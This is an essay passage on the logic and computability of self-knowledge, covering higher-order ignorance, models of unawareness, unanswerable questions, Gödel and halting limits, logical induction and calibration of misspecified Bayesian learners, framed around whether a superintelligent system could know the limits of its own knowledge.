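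This is hard to accept as an account of ordinary knowledge. If a reliable clerk told the passenger that one of the thousand departure times he had memorised was out of date, most people would say the passenger now knew he had a gap in his knowledge that he couldn't locate. One can take this as a reason to doubt S4, or keep S4 and express the passenger's modesty as a credence, since being 99 per cent sure that one of his times is wrong is consistent with the theorem.

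Positive introspection, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, is the assumption to doubt. A quiz contestant with a name on the tip of her tongue may truthfully say that she does not know whether she knows it. Fine shows that in the modal logic T, which lacks the principle, any pattern of ignorance across the orders is consistent, even ignorance at exactly the prime-numbered orders. An agent can also know of its second-order ignorance, which is not knowing whether it is ignorant of something. Suppose Ada judges by eye whether a tank is 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres deep, and at each depth she can rule out every other depth except the next one up. If the tank is 1 metre deep, she knows that it is at most 2 metres deep. But she can't rule out a depth of 2 metres, at which she would not know this, so she can't tell whether she is ignorant of it. At 2 metres she couldn't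 tell either, because she couldn't rule out 3 metres, at which she would know that the tank is more than 2 metres deep. So when the tank is 1 metre deep, she has second-order ignorance at both depths she considers possible, and therefore knows that she has it.

If the depth is 1 metre, she leaves open 1 and 2, and knows p. If it is 2 metres, she leaves open 2 and 3, and is ignorant whether p. If it is 3 metres, she leaves open 3 and 4, and knows ¬p. At 1 metre she cannot tell whether she is ignorant whether p, because she is not ignorant at 1 but would be at 2. This is second-order ignorance. She would have it at 2 metres too, because she would be ignorant at 2 but not at 3. Since she has it at both depths she leaves open when the depth is 1 metre, she knows there that she has it. She can know this only because she does not know that she knows p.

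Fine mentions one more logic, S4M, in which an agent can never rule out that it already knows the answer. It is the logic of Plato's politician. The four logics give four different verdicts:

| Logic | Assumption about the agent | Knowledge of its own ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| T | What it knows is true | Possible at every order, never required |
| S4 | It also knows what it knows | Possible for first-order ignorance, impossible for second-order |
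| S5 | It also knows what it does not know | Required |
| S4M | S4, and it can never rule out that it knows the answer | Impossible |

All four are consistent, so logic alone cannot determine which one describes a given machine. Speaking of a machine's beliefs instead of its knowledge does not help, because Fine's theorem also holds for belief, as long as the believer is consistent and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it.

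### Lacking the concept

The passenger can ask whether the timetable has changed, but the householder cannot ask about carbon monoxide without having the concept. Economists are interested in such unawareness because two parties cannot write a contract to cover something neither has thought of. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, mention a case from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations could rule out his driveway. He did not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say he knew that he did not know about them. Any model of unawareness must therefore give up negative introspection.

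A standard model lists all the possible states of the world and treats an event as the set of states in which it happens. Dekel and colleagues use a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story to show the difficulty of representing unawareness in such a model. A human intruder would make the dog bark, a canine intruder would make the cat howl, and if nobody came the night would be silent. On a silent night, Watson draws no conclusion and leaves all three states open. He does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know. If unawareness is defined as a lack of knowledge at every level, then Watson is unaware of the human intruder. But the model then oddly implies that he is aware of being unaware of the human intruder.

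To exclude this, Dekel and colleagues lay down three conditions, here with the householder's gas leak as the event:

- Plausibility: if he is unaware of the leak, he does not know that there is one, and he does not know that he does not know.
- KU introspection: he never knows that he is unaware of the leak in particular.
- AU introspection: if he is unaware of the leak, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

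Most models also assume necessitation, which means that everyone knows whatever is true in every state, such as that it is either raining or not. Together these conditions lead to a contradiction. Suppose the householder is unaware of the leak. By KU introspection, there is no state in which he knows that he is unaware of it. The statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the leak" is therefore true in every state, so by necessitation he knows it. But by AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of the leak, and plausibility then implies that he does not know that same statement.

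Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, puts the proof in one line. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of event E, Ω the set of all states, ∅ the empty set, and ⊆ "is contained in":

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

So there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also replaced necessitation with the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, the agent can be unaware of something only if it knows nothing at all, so a man who had never heard of carbon monoxide would not know his own address.

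People do lack concepts, so the fault must lie in the models. Dekel and colleagues trace it to the states, which serve as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. The analyst's descriptions include carbon monoxide, which a householder who lacks the concept cannot describe.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem does not rule out standard models. Some states in a model represent situations the analyst wants to describe, and others represent only possibilities the agent leaves open. An economist modeling rational traders who think each other irrational has to include states in which they are irrational, without claiming that they ever are. Dekel and colleagues argue that their three conditions are true of real situations, but their proof needs those conditions to hold in every state.

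The conditions require exceptions. In the real situation, the householder does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the leak. Models usually represent this with a state in which he does know that he is unaware, and that state violates KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the real state. In that state, the agent is unaware of something but still knows every event that is true in all states.

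They also find a new way for standard models to fail. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a standard model, an agent aware of one event is then aware of every event. Events in these models are sets of states, so any event A is the same as "A and T", where T is the event that is always true. An agent aware of A is therefore aware of T. T is the same as "not F", where F is the impossible event, so the agent is also aware of F. F is the same as "F and B" for any event B, so the agent is aware of B too.

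Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by denying that someone aware of a combination must be aware of its parts. For example, a figure is a square exactly when it is both a square and a rhombus, so the two descriptions refer to the same event. A child can be aware of that event by thinking about squares, without having the concept of a rhombus. The denial is less convincing if "aware" means able to understand a sentence, since nobody understands "it is a square and a rhombus" without understanding "rhombus".

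In 2006 the economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided the problem in another way, by replacing the single list of states with several lists, some more detailed than others. Schipper explains their model with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but not of a possible innovation. A buyer has thought of the innovation, which would add $20, but not of the lawsuit. The most detailed list has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. The owner's list has two, with and without the lawsuit, and the buyer's has two, with and without the innovation. The last list has a single state, described without reference to either.

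Whatever the real state, the owner considers only the two states on his own list possible. In both, the buyer is using the list that mentions neither event, so the owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit. No state on the owner's list specifies whether the innovation will happen. The proof by Dekel and colleagues therefore fails here, because a statement about something the agent has not thought of is no longer trivially true on the agent's own list. If the buyer offers $100 a share, the owner thinks the shares are worth at most $100 and the buyer thinks they are worth at least $100. Both are glad to trade, and neither has any reason to suspect that he has overlooked something.

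*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) keeps one collection of states but lets them be incomplete. A state might specify that Ann plays "up" in a game but leave open what Bob plays, and more detailed states can fill in his move. For each state, the model specifies which others the agent can entertain. Roughly, an agent is aware of an event if, starting from any state she can entertain, she can go on to entertain more detailed ones in which the event happens and in which it does not.

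Holliday avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening plausibility. The proof shows where plausibility must fail if the other conditions are kept. The householder is unaware of being unaware of the leak, but he "knows" that he does not know about this unawareness, because his not knowing is true in every state. This knowledge is harmless because he knows the trivial event under some description he understands, such as "it is raining or it is not", which does not give him the concept of carbon monoxide.

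Holliday also argues against a popular definition, under which someone is unaware of something exactly when they do not know it and do not know that they do not know it. An investor might believe he knows that a firm is profitable when it is a fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, and he does not know that he does not know, but he is aware of the question and has answered it wrongly. His mistake may come from being unaware of something else, such as a sophisticated kind of fraud. Under the definition, overconfidence and missing concepts would be the same thing, though they call for different remedies.

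### Knowing that there is something, but not what

A householder who is unaware of carbon monoxide cannot know that he is unaware of it. He can still know that a heating engineer could think of things about his boiler that he could not, and this is reason enough to call one. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) sets out a logic, first published in 2006, that can express such knowledge. It gives the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of something useful that she herself is not aware of, but she cannot know what it is, because then she would be aware of it.

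The logic builds on earlier work by Halpern and Ronald Fagin, which distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. An agent implicitly knows whatever is true in all the worlds it leaves open. It explicitly knows a sentence, written X, if it implicitly knows it and is also aware of it, written A. Halpern and Rêgo add the quantifier ∃, "there is". Two similar formulas then have very different meanings:

X(∃x ¬Ax): the agent knows that there is something it is unaware of.

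∃x X(¬Ax): there is something of which the agent knows that it is unaware of it.

Someone can know that there is something they are unaware of without knowing what it is. In one model, an investor has thought about the stock index but not about Amazon's upcoming earnings announcement, and his broker has thought about both. The investor is aware of the sentence "there is something my broker is aware of and I am not", and it is true in every world he considers possible, so he explicitly knows it. He does not know that the missing item is Amazon's earnings, because he is not aware of any sentence about them.

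This comes close to the modest self-knowledge that the argument for a yes requires. But in the first version of the logic, the agent had too much of it. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, point out that, under the usual assumptions, an agent in that logic could never be uncertain whether it was aware of everything. As with S5, this result came from an assumption in the model. All worlds shared one language, and the agent was aware of the same sentences in every world it considered possible. If its vocabulary fell short of the shared language in one of those worlds, it fell short in all of them, so the agent knew that there was something it was unaware of.

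Halpern and Rêgo repaired this by letting the language differ from world to world. An agent can now consider possible both a world whose language contains only the agent's own concepts and a world whose language contains more, in which case it does not know whether it is missing anything. The revised logic allows an agent to know that it is unaware of something but does not require it. Whether an agent knows this depends on its evidence, and the doctor has good evidence because she has met specialists. A superintelligence that surpassed everyone it could consult would lack this kind of evidence. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as its own record of acquiring new concepts. In probabilistic terms, it would have to decide how much credence to give the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is none of the possibilities it has listed.

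The philosopher Nicholas Rescher draws the same distinction for facts in general in *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009). In his example, we can know that someone is in the Library of Congress without knowing who. Similarly, everyone can know that there are facts they do not know, but by Fitch's reasoning nobody can point to one and say "this is a fact, and I don't know it". Some of his examples are about the outside world rather than the knower's own mind. We know that speed limits have saved many lives, but we cannot say whose. Others depend on missing concepts. Julius Caesar could not have known that there was tungsten in his sword, however clever he was, because nobody in his time had the concept of tungsten.

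Rescher also argues that ignorance does not disappear when knowers pool what they know. If one person does not know a first fact and another does not know a second, neither knows both. Joining together a fact that each person does not know therefore gives a long conjunction that nobody knows. The same holds for a group of superintelligences if each is ignorant of something, although they might learn the whole conjunction at once by telling each other the parts they know.

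### Naming a question that nobody will ever answer

It is harder to name a question that will never be answered than one that we cannot answer today. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought it foolish to try. In 1887 he gave the example of Auguste Comte, who had declared that humans could never discover the chemical composition of the stars, which scientists later did. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, retells a similar story from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford publicly dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. The next day Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

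Such stories prove little by themselves, because people remember the predictions of "never" that failed and forget the ones that have held so far. Rescher gives a better reason to doubt these predictions, which is that future science will use concepts nobody has yet, so nobody can now tell which questions it will be able to answer. Aristotle, for example, could not have considered what quantum electrodynamics would explain. Raleigh sees this as at least some reason to think that we can never be sure a particular scientific question will remain unanswered, even though we can be confident that some will, since nobody is going to count the molecules in every thumbnail.

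Rescher went further, but Raleigh points out that he contradicts himself. Rescher says that we cannot identify a scientific question that will never be answered, but he also says that we can never settle whether such questions exist. If he is right that we can never settle this, he has identified a question that will never be answered.

Raleigh turns the slip into a proof. Let Q be the question "Is there a specific yes-or-no question about the world that we can identify as one we will never answer?" Suppose we knew that Q would never be answered. We would then have identified such a question, so the answer to Q would be yes, and we would have answered it. So we cannot know that Q will never be answered, even if it never is.

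A second proof concerns the question R, which asks whether Q will ever be answered. The first proof shows that we can never know that Q will go unanswered. Suppose we also knew that we could never know that Q *will* be answered. We would then have identified R as an unanswerable question, so the answer to Q would again be yes. But then we would know that Q had been answered, which contradicts the supposition. It may therefore be true that we can never know that Q will be answered, but we cannot know that this is true.

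Raleigh uses "we" to mean every physical knower of any species, at any place or time in the universe, and the proofs don't depend on how intelligent the knower is. They do assume that Q and R are genuine questions about the world. Raleigh allows that a later science might find them confused, as physicists did with questions about the speed of the Earth through the ether. The second proof also assumes that anyone who has answered Q knows that they have, which is a weak form of positive introspection. Raleigh considers this assumption safe here, although he regards the general principle as controversial.

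These proofs rule out knowledge but not high credence. A historian can be almost certain that nobody will ever learn what Caesar had for breakfast on the day he died, and can reasonably stop looking. A superintelligence could likewise rank its open questions by how likely each is to be answered and how much effort that would take, and revise the ranking whenever it acquired a new concept.

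## Why a program cannot recognise every gap in its own knowledge

Logic does not settle whether a machine can satisfy negative introspection, which means always knowing what it does not know. Computability theory, which studies what programs can work out, shows that a program can always tell what is missing if it only looks things up, but not if it also reasons from what it has stored.

### Looking things up and working things out

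Suppose a railway stores 5,000 departure times in a database, and someone asks whether a train leaves for Lyon at 06:15. The program compares the question with every entry. If nothing matches, it reports that it has no such entry, and this report is always right because the list is finite. If the program's beliefs are simply its entries, it can tell exactly which beliefs it has and which it lacks. (This is true only of belief, because an entry may be out of date.)

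A superintelligence would presumably also draw conclusions from what it had stored. Imagine a program, the searcher, that tries to prove that other programs halt, or eventually finish running, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Given a program Q, the searcher generates every possible proof in order of length and checks whether the last line states that Q halts. If Q does halt, the searcher will eventually find a proof, because a step-by-step record of Q's run supplies one. If Q never halts and the axioms are true, no such proof exists, and the searcher runs for ever without reporting anything.

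*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) gives an example that could serve as Q. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and halt if it finds any. Fermat asserted in 1637 that there are none, and Andrew Wiles proved him right more than 350 years later, so the program never halts. A searcher that had started on it in 1637 would still be running, and its records would look the same as if the proof were merely very long.

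To satisfy negative introspection, the searcher would have to identify every program that it will never prove to halt. Identifying a program in this way would amount to saying that it never halts. Together with the proofs, these results would settle whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. His proof works much like Wolpert's lamp. For any program meant to determine whether other programs halt, one can write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite.

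The philosopher Manuel Bremer gives a general version of the argument in *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious*. He considers a system that believes all the theorems of some logic and nothing else. The logic is undecidable, which means that no program can tell for every sentence whether it is a theorem. The argument then runs:

1. One program can list all the sentences of the language, and another can list all the theorems.
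2. Take any sentence. The system either believes it or does not.
3. If the system believes it, positive introspection ensures that the system reports this, so the sentence is a theorem.
4. If the system does not believe it, negative introspection ensures that the system reports that, so the sentence is not a theorem.
5. The reports would therefore sort all sentences into theorems and non-theorems. No program can do this, so no program can produce all the reports.

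Bremer blames negative introspection and not positive introspection, because the program that lists the theorems can already supply the reports in step 3.

He concludes that negative introspection is "unacceptable across the board", which is stronger than his argument allows. The argument rules out a program that recognises all its gaps, but a program might still recognise many of them. Charlesworth mentions software that proves that some operating system programs halt, and other software that proves that some practical programs never halt. The argument also assumes that the system already believes everything it could ever derive. If it believes only the conclusions it has reached so far, it is in the same position as the railway database.

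Economists often use S5 to describe rational players. The result implies that S5 cannot describe a player who has exactly the reasoning ability of some computing machine and knows whatever he can prove.

Even simple machines satisfy S5 in another sense of "know". Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?*, use an external notion of knowledge, in which a machine knows, roughly, whatever is true in every situation compatible with its internal state. Engineers can use this notion to design and analyse complex systems, but the machine itself doesn't have to compute anything. In this sense, the searcher knew from the start that Fermat's program never halts, because that is true in every situation. This kind of knowledge could not make a machine more cautious, since the machine may have no way to use it.

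### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

Suppose someone improves the searcher so that it also looks for proofs that a program never halts, then runs it on a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction. Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program never halts, but it cannot prove that the searcher will never find a proof that the program halts.

The reason is that if a mathematical theory could prove that even one sentence has no proof in it, it could also prove its own consistency. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. The theorem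 applies to consistent theories whose axioms a program can list. So although Peano arithmetic proves that the loop runs for ever, it cannot rule out that it also proves that the loop stops.

If "provable" replaces "known", positive introspection holds and negative introspection fails completely. When the searcher has found a proof, it can check the proof line by line, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the proof exists. But Peano arithmetic can never prove that a statement has no proof. This limit is more severe than Bremer's result about undecidable logics, which shows only that a program must miss some of its gaps.

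A supervisor that used a stronger system, such as set theory, could confirm that the searcher will never prove that the loop halts, because set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the supervisor could not do the same for itself, and a supervisor placed above it would have the same limitation.

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz applies the theorem to belief. He supposes that a program could list all the mathematical sentences a mind believes, and that these sentences are consistent with Peano arithmetic. He shows that their consequences cannot include the arithmetical sentence stating that they are consistent. He thinks this also holds for a mind that is not mechanical, as long as it is aware of what it believes. If so, human mathematicians share this difficulty with machines.

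A reader objected that someone could believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing the enormous arithmetical sentence that encodes this, and Schwarz accepted that his argument has a gap. A machine could likewise be reasonably confident, because of its record, that the software it runs on is consistent, even though Gödel's theorem limits what it can prove.

### A program that contains its own text

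These limits do not arise because programs lack access to themselves. It is easy to write a program that contains a complete description of its own text. The trick also works in English:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction produces exactly the text above. Because the text uses the same phrase once as an instruction and once as material to copy, it doesn't need an endless series of copies within copies. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine.

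The forum post *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* uses the same trick to give a machine a model of itself and the world around it. The machine is too small to hold a full record of itself and its world, but it can store the equations that generate the record and work out parts of it as needed. However, it cannot answer every question about the model. Some answers take longer to compute than the machine has before it must act, and some questions have no answer. For example, if the machine has to predict its first output and then output the opposite, the calculation may never finish. In that case there is no first output, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not say what it would be.

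A program that knows its own code still has unavoidable gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a program M lists everything it knows, including whatever it can derive from what it has listed, and everything on the list is true. Let D be a program that reads through M's list and halts only when it finds the sentence "D never halts". If M listed that sentence, D would find it and halt, making the sentence false. So M never lists the sentence, which means that D never halts and M can never know this.

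This reasoning uses the facts that D reads M's list and that everything on the list is true. If M knew both facts, it could reason the same way and add "D never halts" to its list. D would then halt, which would make that statement false. So a truthful machine cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful.

A machine can know that everything it knows is true, or it can know exactly which program it is, but not both. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) recounts that the logician William Reinhardt proved the two inconsistent, and that Timothy Carlson later showed that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which. Alexander constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that everything it knows is true.

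For each number n, Alexander writes down a set of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic and, in effect, the statement "I know exactly what program n lists". A program can list everything that follows from these axioms, but for most values of n its list will differ from program n's, so the statement will be false. Kleene's recursion theorem, which generalises the technique behind quines (programs that print their own code), guarantees that the two lists are the same for some n. Alexander proves that all the axioms of the machine with that n are true, so the machine knows only truths, but he deliberately leaves out the axiom stating this.

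If someone writes D for this machine, the machine can prove that it is either wrong or ignorant about D. If it ever lists "D never halts", that sentence is false. If it never lists the sentence, then D never halts, and the machine has missed a truth. But the machine cannot prove that it is ignorant, because it would have to prove that it will never list "D never halts". It would follow that D never halts, so the machine would list the sentence after all.

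This gives limited support to the argument that a superintelligent system would know the limits of its own knowledge. A program that knows its own code can be certain that it is imperfect, even without a history of surprises, and can even name a question on which it is imperfect. But the question is artificial, and the proof gives the program no reason to be less confident about medicine or trains.

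### Two theorems about self-awareness

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) claim in *Impossibility Results in AI* that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a model that predicts it. They assume that the agent has limited computing resources and that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them. They also assume that information takes time to travel, and that awareness of a process can lag behind it only by a limited time. Finally, they assume that the agent's processes can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from each monitoring process to the process it monitors.

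Suppose an agent has 100 units of computing power and every process uses at least one. It can then run at most 100 processes at once. The argument is therefore right that if the arrows from monitors to the processes they monitor never form a circle, following them backwards from any process must eventually lead to one that nothing monitors.

The case in which the arrows form a circle is harder. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat the connected processes as one larger process and argue that no process can be aware of itself, because its awareness would be part of the process and it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. But a quine describes all of itself, including the part that does the describing, without an endless series of descriptions. Monitoring a process as it runs may be harder than describing its text, because information takes time to travel, but their proof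 does not use that delay. They call the proof a sketch and leave open whether circles of awareness are possible.

Even if the theorem is true, it doesn't show that an agent must be ignorant of anything important about itself. The process the agent doesn't monitor might be trivial, and an agent can know that a process is running, and know its code, without monitoring it.

The Comprehensibility Theorem, which Charlesworth first published in 2006, has a rigorous proof. It concerns an agent A and a piece of software S that tries to determine whether programs halt. S may give wrong answers or none at all. A may also make mistakes, and does not have to be a program. The theorem states that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about S's correctness, then A can correctly deduce that there is some halting problem that A can solve and S cannot. For this, A must be able to prove, for every program,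 whether S gives a wrong answer about it. If S does answer, A must be able to prove what the answer is whenever such a proof exists. A must also be able to prove that S's outputs are always attempts to answer the question.

Charlesworth first explains the idea informally, with a program called CheckMate that queries S about whether CheckMate halts. If S answers that it does, CheckMate runs for ever, and if S answers that it does not, CheckMate halts. Any answer from S is therefore wrong. If A can prove which wrong answer S gives, A can give the opposite, correct answer. If A can prove that S does not give a wrong answer, S must give no answer, so CheckMate waits for ever and A can correctly answer that it never halts.

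Now let S be a program that exactly reproduces A's own answers. If A could deduce the required facts about S, A could solve a halting problem that A cannot solve, which is a contradiction. So no agent can deduce all these facts about itself.

To reach a conclusion about self-understanding, Charlesworth adds an assumption, based on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding something in the physical universe requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth does not say whether he accepts this assumption. If it is true, no agent can fully understand itself.

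The theorem sets an extremely high standard for self-knowledge. The agent must be able to prove, for each of infinitely many programs, whether it would answer wrongly. An agent that could do this for every program except its own version of CheckMate would fail, although it would understand itself very well for most purposes.

### "Not yet"

The searcher can always report that it has not found a proof yet, because at any step it has checked only a finite number of proofs and can look through its records, just as the railway's program looks through its entries. Perlis suggests in *Languages with Self Reference II* that remedies for the paradoxes of self-reference may depend partly on a distinction between "dynamic" and "static" notions of provability and belief. Adding time can help, for example, if D reads only what M lists in its first million steps. M can wait until those steps are over,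 check that "D never halts" was not on the list, and then add it. The sentence stays true because D has stopped reading.

Such reports are reliable, but the searcher cannot use them to decide whether to keep looking. For programs of any given length, there is a limit to how long one can run before halting, and any that runs longer will never halt. But no program can compute this limit for every length, so the searcher cannot work out in general how long to wait. Even an estimate of its chance of success would help.

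Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to such estimates. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Calculation alone can settle the claim, but someone who has not done the calculation is uncertain. The laws of probability do not allow for this uncertainty, because they require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of that sum.

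Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat credences as market prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, while a slow program proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who is restricted to efficient calculations and risks only a limited amount could make unlimited profits from these prices.

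Suppose the reasoner priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could sell a share each time and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents a share. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. The same method works for halting. Given an easily generated series of programs that never halt, a logical inductor learns to assign almost no probability to their halting within any time limit a program can compute. It does not have to prove first that they run for ever.

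A logical inductor also learns what its own credences are. If its credence in a sentence is 0.4, it becomes nearly certain that this credence lies between, say, 0.39 and 0.41. The sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5" seems to lead to a contradiction. If the credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true and the inductor should raise its credence, and otherwise the sentence is false and the inductor should lower its credence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credence approaches 0.5. The inductor avoids contradiction because it knows its own credences very precisely but not exactly.

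This is a workable substitute for part of negative introspection. A reasoner that knows its credence is 0.4 knows it has not settled the question, even if it cannot tell whether it ever will. Such a reasoner can also deal sensibly with its inability to prove its own consistency. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length it can compute in advance.

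A logical inductor also treats its present credences as provisional and trusts its future ones more. If it learned that its credence in some sentence would be at least 0.9 next year, it would already give the sentence a credence of about 0.9 or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, describes this as the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning process.

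Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and does not select what to reason about. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or after a time that they can bound only poorly. In the talk *What would I do?*, Garrabrant says that the probabilities will be good "for large n", where n is both the day and a number in the sentence being assigned a probability. The definition allows any prices over a finite period, so a logical inductor would still be one if the prices of its first billion days were replaced with arbitrary ones. A machine could therefore meet the definition and still be badly wrong about its own credences for as long as anyone used it.

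## How much confidence a learner should hold back for what it does not know

Suppose a learner is 99 per cent sure that a bridge will hold, and then admits that there is much it does not know. It could now be 98 per cent sure, or 60, or still 99. The argument that a superintelligent system would know its limits supports only the conclusion that the learner "should be less sure", without giving a figure. Standard probability theory doesn't supply one either, because it can't account for the admission unless the learner set aside some probability at the start for what it does not know.

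### A list without the truth on it

A Bayesian learner divides a total credence of 1 among a list of hypotheses. Evidence moves credence between them, but the total remains 1, so the learner is always certain that the truth is on the list. It can doubt that the truth is among its specific hypotheses only if the list also includes a catch-all, the hypothesis that all the others are false.

Imagine a learner that considers only two possibilities about a coin: that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent. It thinks them equally likely. In fact the coin is fair, and 200 tosses give 100 heads. Each head is 0.6/0.3 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, and each tail 0.4/0.7 times as likely, so the odds in favour of 60 per cent become

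(0.6/0.3)¹⁰⁰ × (0.4/0.7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 630,000 to 1.

The learner is now almost certain of something false, and more evidence would make it more certain. After 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, the odds would be about 10^58 to 1. Statisticians call such a learner misspecified. It shifts its credence to whichever listed hypothesis predicts the data best, even if that hypothesis predicts them badly.

A second opinion may not help if it comes from a learner with the same list. If that learner starts out at 9 to 1 in favour of 30 per cent, the 200 tosses leave it at 70,000 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent. The two learners' agreement looks like good evidence that they are right, because they began far apart.

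A statistician could see that something was wrong without having a better hypothesis. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time averages 120 heads in 200 tosses, and gives 100 or fewer in less than one run in 300. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, and does not test whether the best of them fits the data well.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI agents which act on their own initiative can fail to notice what they don't know. Designers usually treat an agent's ignorance as low confidence about things it already represents. If the representation leaves out something important, the agent can be well calibrated about everything it does represent and still carry on in a new kind of situation, because nothing triggers a warning.

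One remedy is to add a third entry to the coin learner's list, "some other bias", with a credence of 1 per cent spread evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. If half the tosses land heads, this entry has about 10 per cent of the credence after 200 tosses, 80 per cent after 400 and more than 99 per cent after 600. A small reserve is therefore enough, provided the learner can specify what the reserve predicts.

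However, this entry is not a true catch-all, because it still assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that the tosses don't affect one another. Suppose a machine makes the coin alternate strictly between heads and tails, a possibility that even the learner's expanded list leaves out. The learner would correctly settle on 50 per cent as the overall frequency of heads, but it would not notice that a tail follows every head.

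### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A learner that says "60 per cent" a thousand times and sees the event happen 500 times has evidence that its forecasts are too high. But Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster, one whose credences obey the laws of probability, must be certain in advance that such a mismatch will not persist.

The theorem concerns a forecaster who gives a probability each day for some event the next day, such as rain, and then learns whether it happened. Someone picks out a set of days to test, by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew when making each forecast. After *k* days, let *p* be the proportion of the chosen days on which it rained, and π the average probability the forecaster gave for rain on those days. If the set of chosen days grows without end, then, according to the forecaster's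 own credences,

p − π → 0 with probability 1.

This is because each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of what will happen. She therefore expects the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average each day, whatever happened before. The differences behave like winnings from a series of fair bets with limited stakes, so their average approaches zero as the number of bets grows.

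Dawid illustrates the consequence with temperatures. Each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding. After many days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 80 per cent of the time. She had thought such a run almost impossible, but it gives her no reason to raise tomorrow's figure, because she already chose that figure using every past result. If she raises it anyway to match her record, she gives one event two probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent.

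The coin learner is a forecaster of this kind. Under its two original hypotheses, the proportion of heads settles at either 30 or 60 per cent, so it gives probability zero to the proportion settling at 50, which is what happens. Dawid also shows that the forecaster's certainty is justified if her list of hypotheses includes the true process, she takes the whole list into account, and the data are enough to tell the hypotheses apart. Under some mild technical conditions, her forecasts will then almost certainly actually be calibrated.

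Dawid found the theorem troubling because he was attracted to Cromwell's rule, which says that only logical impossibilities should have probability zero. Poor calibration is possible, yet a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. He concluded that she should treat her credences as a hospital treats a diagnostic program, using them while they work and changing them when they plainly fail. He admitted that this was incoherent and was not guaranteed to improve her forecasts.

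In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to ensure good forecasts. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes the forecaster has settled beforehand how she would respond to every possible piece of news, including scientific theories that nobody has yet published. No human can do this, so people often have good reason to revise their credences in ways they had not planned. A superintelligence could plan for more than people can, but the limits on embedded systems suggest it could not plan for everything.

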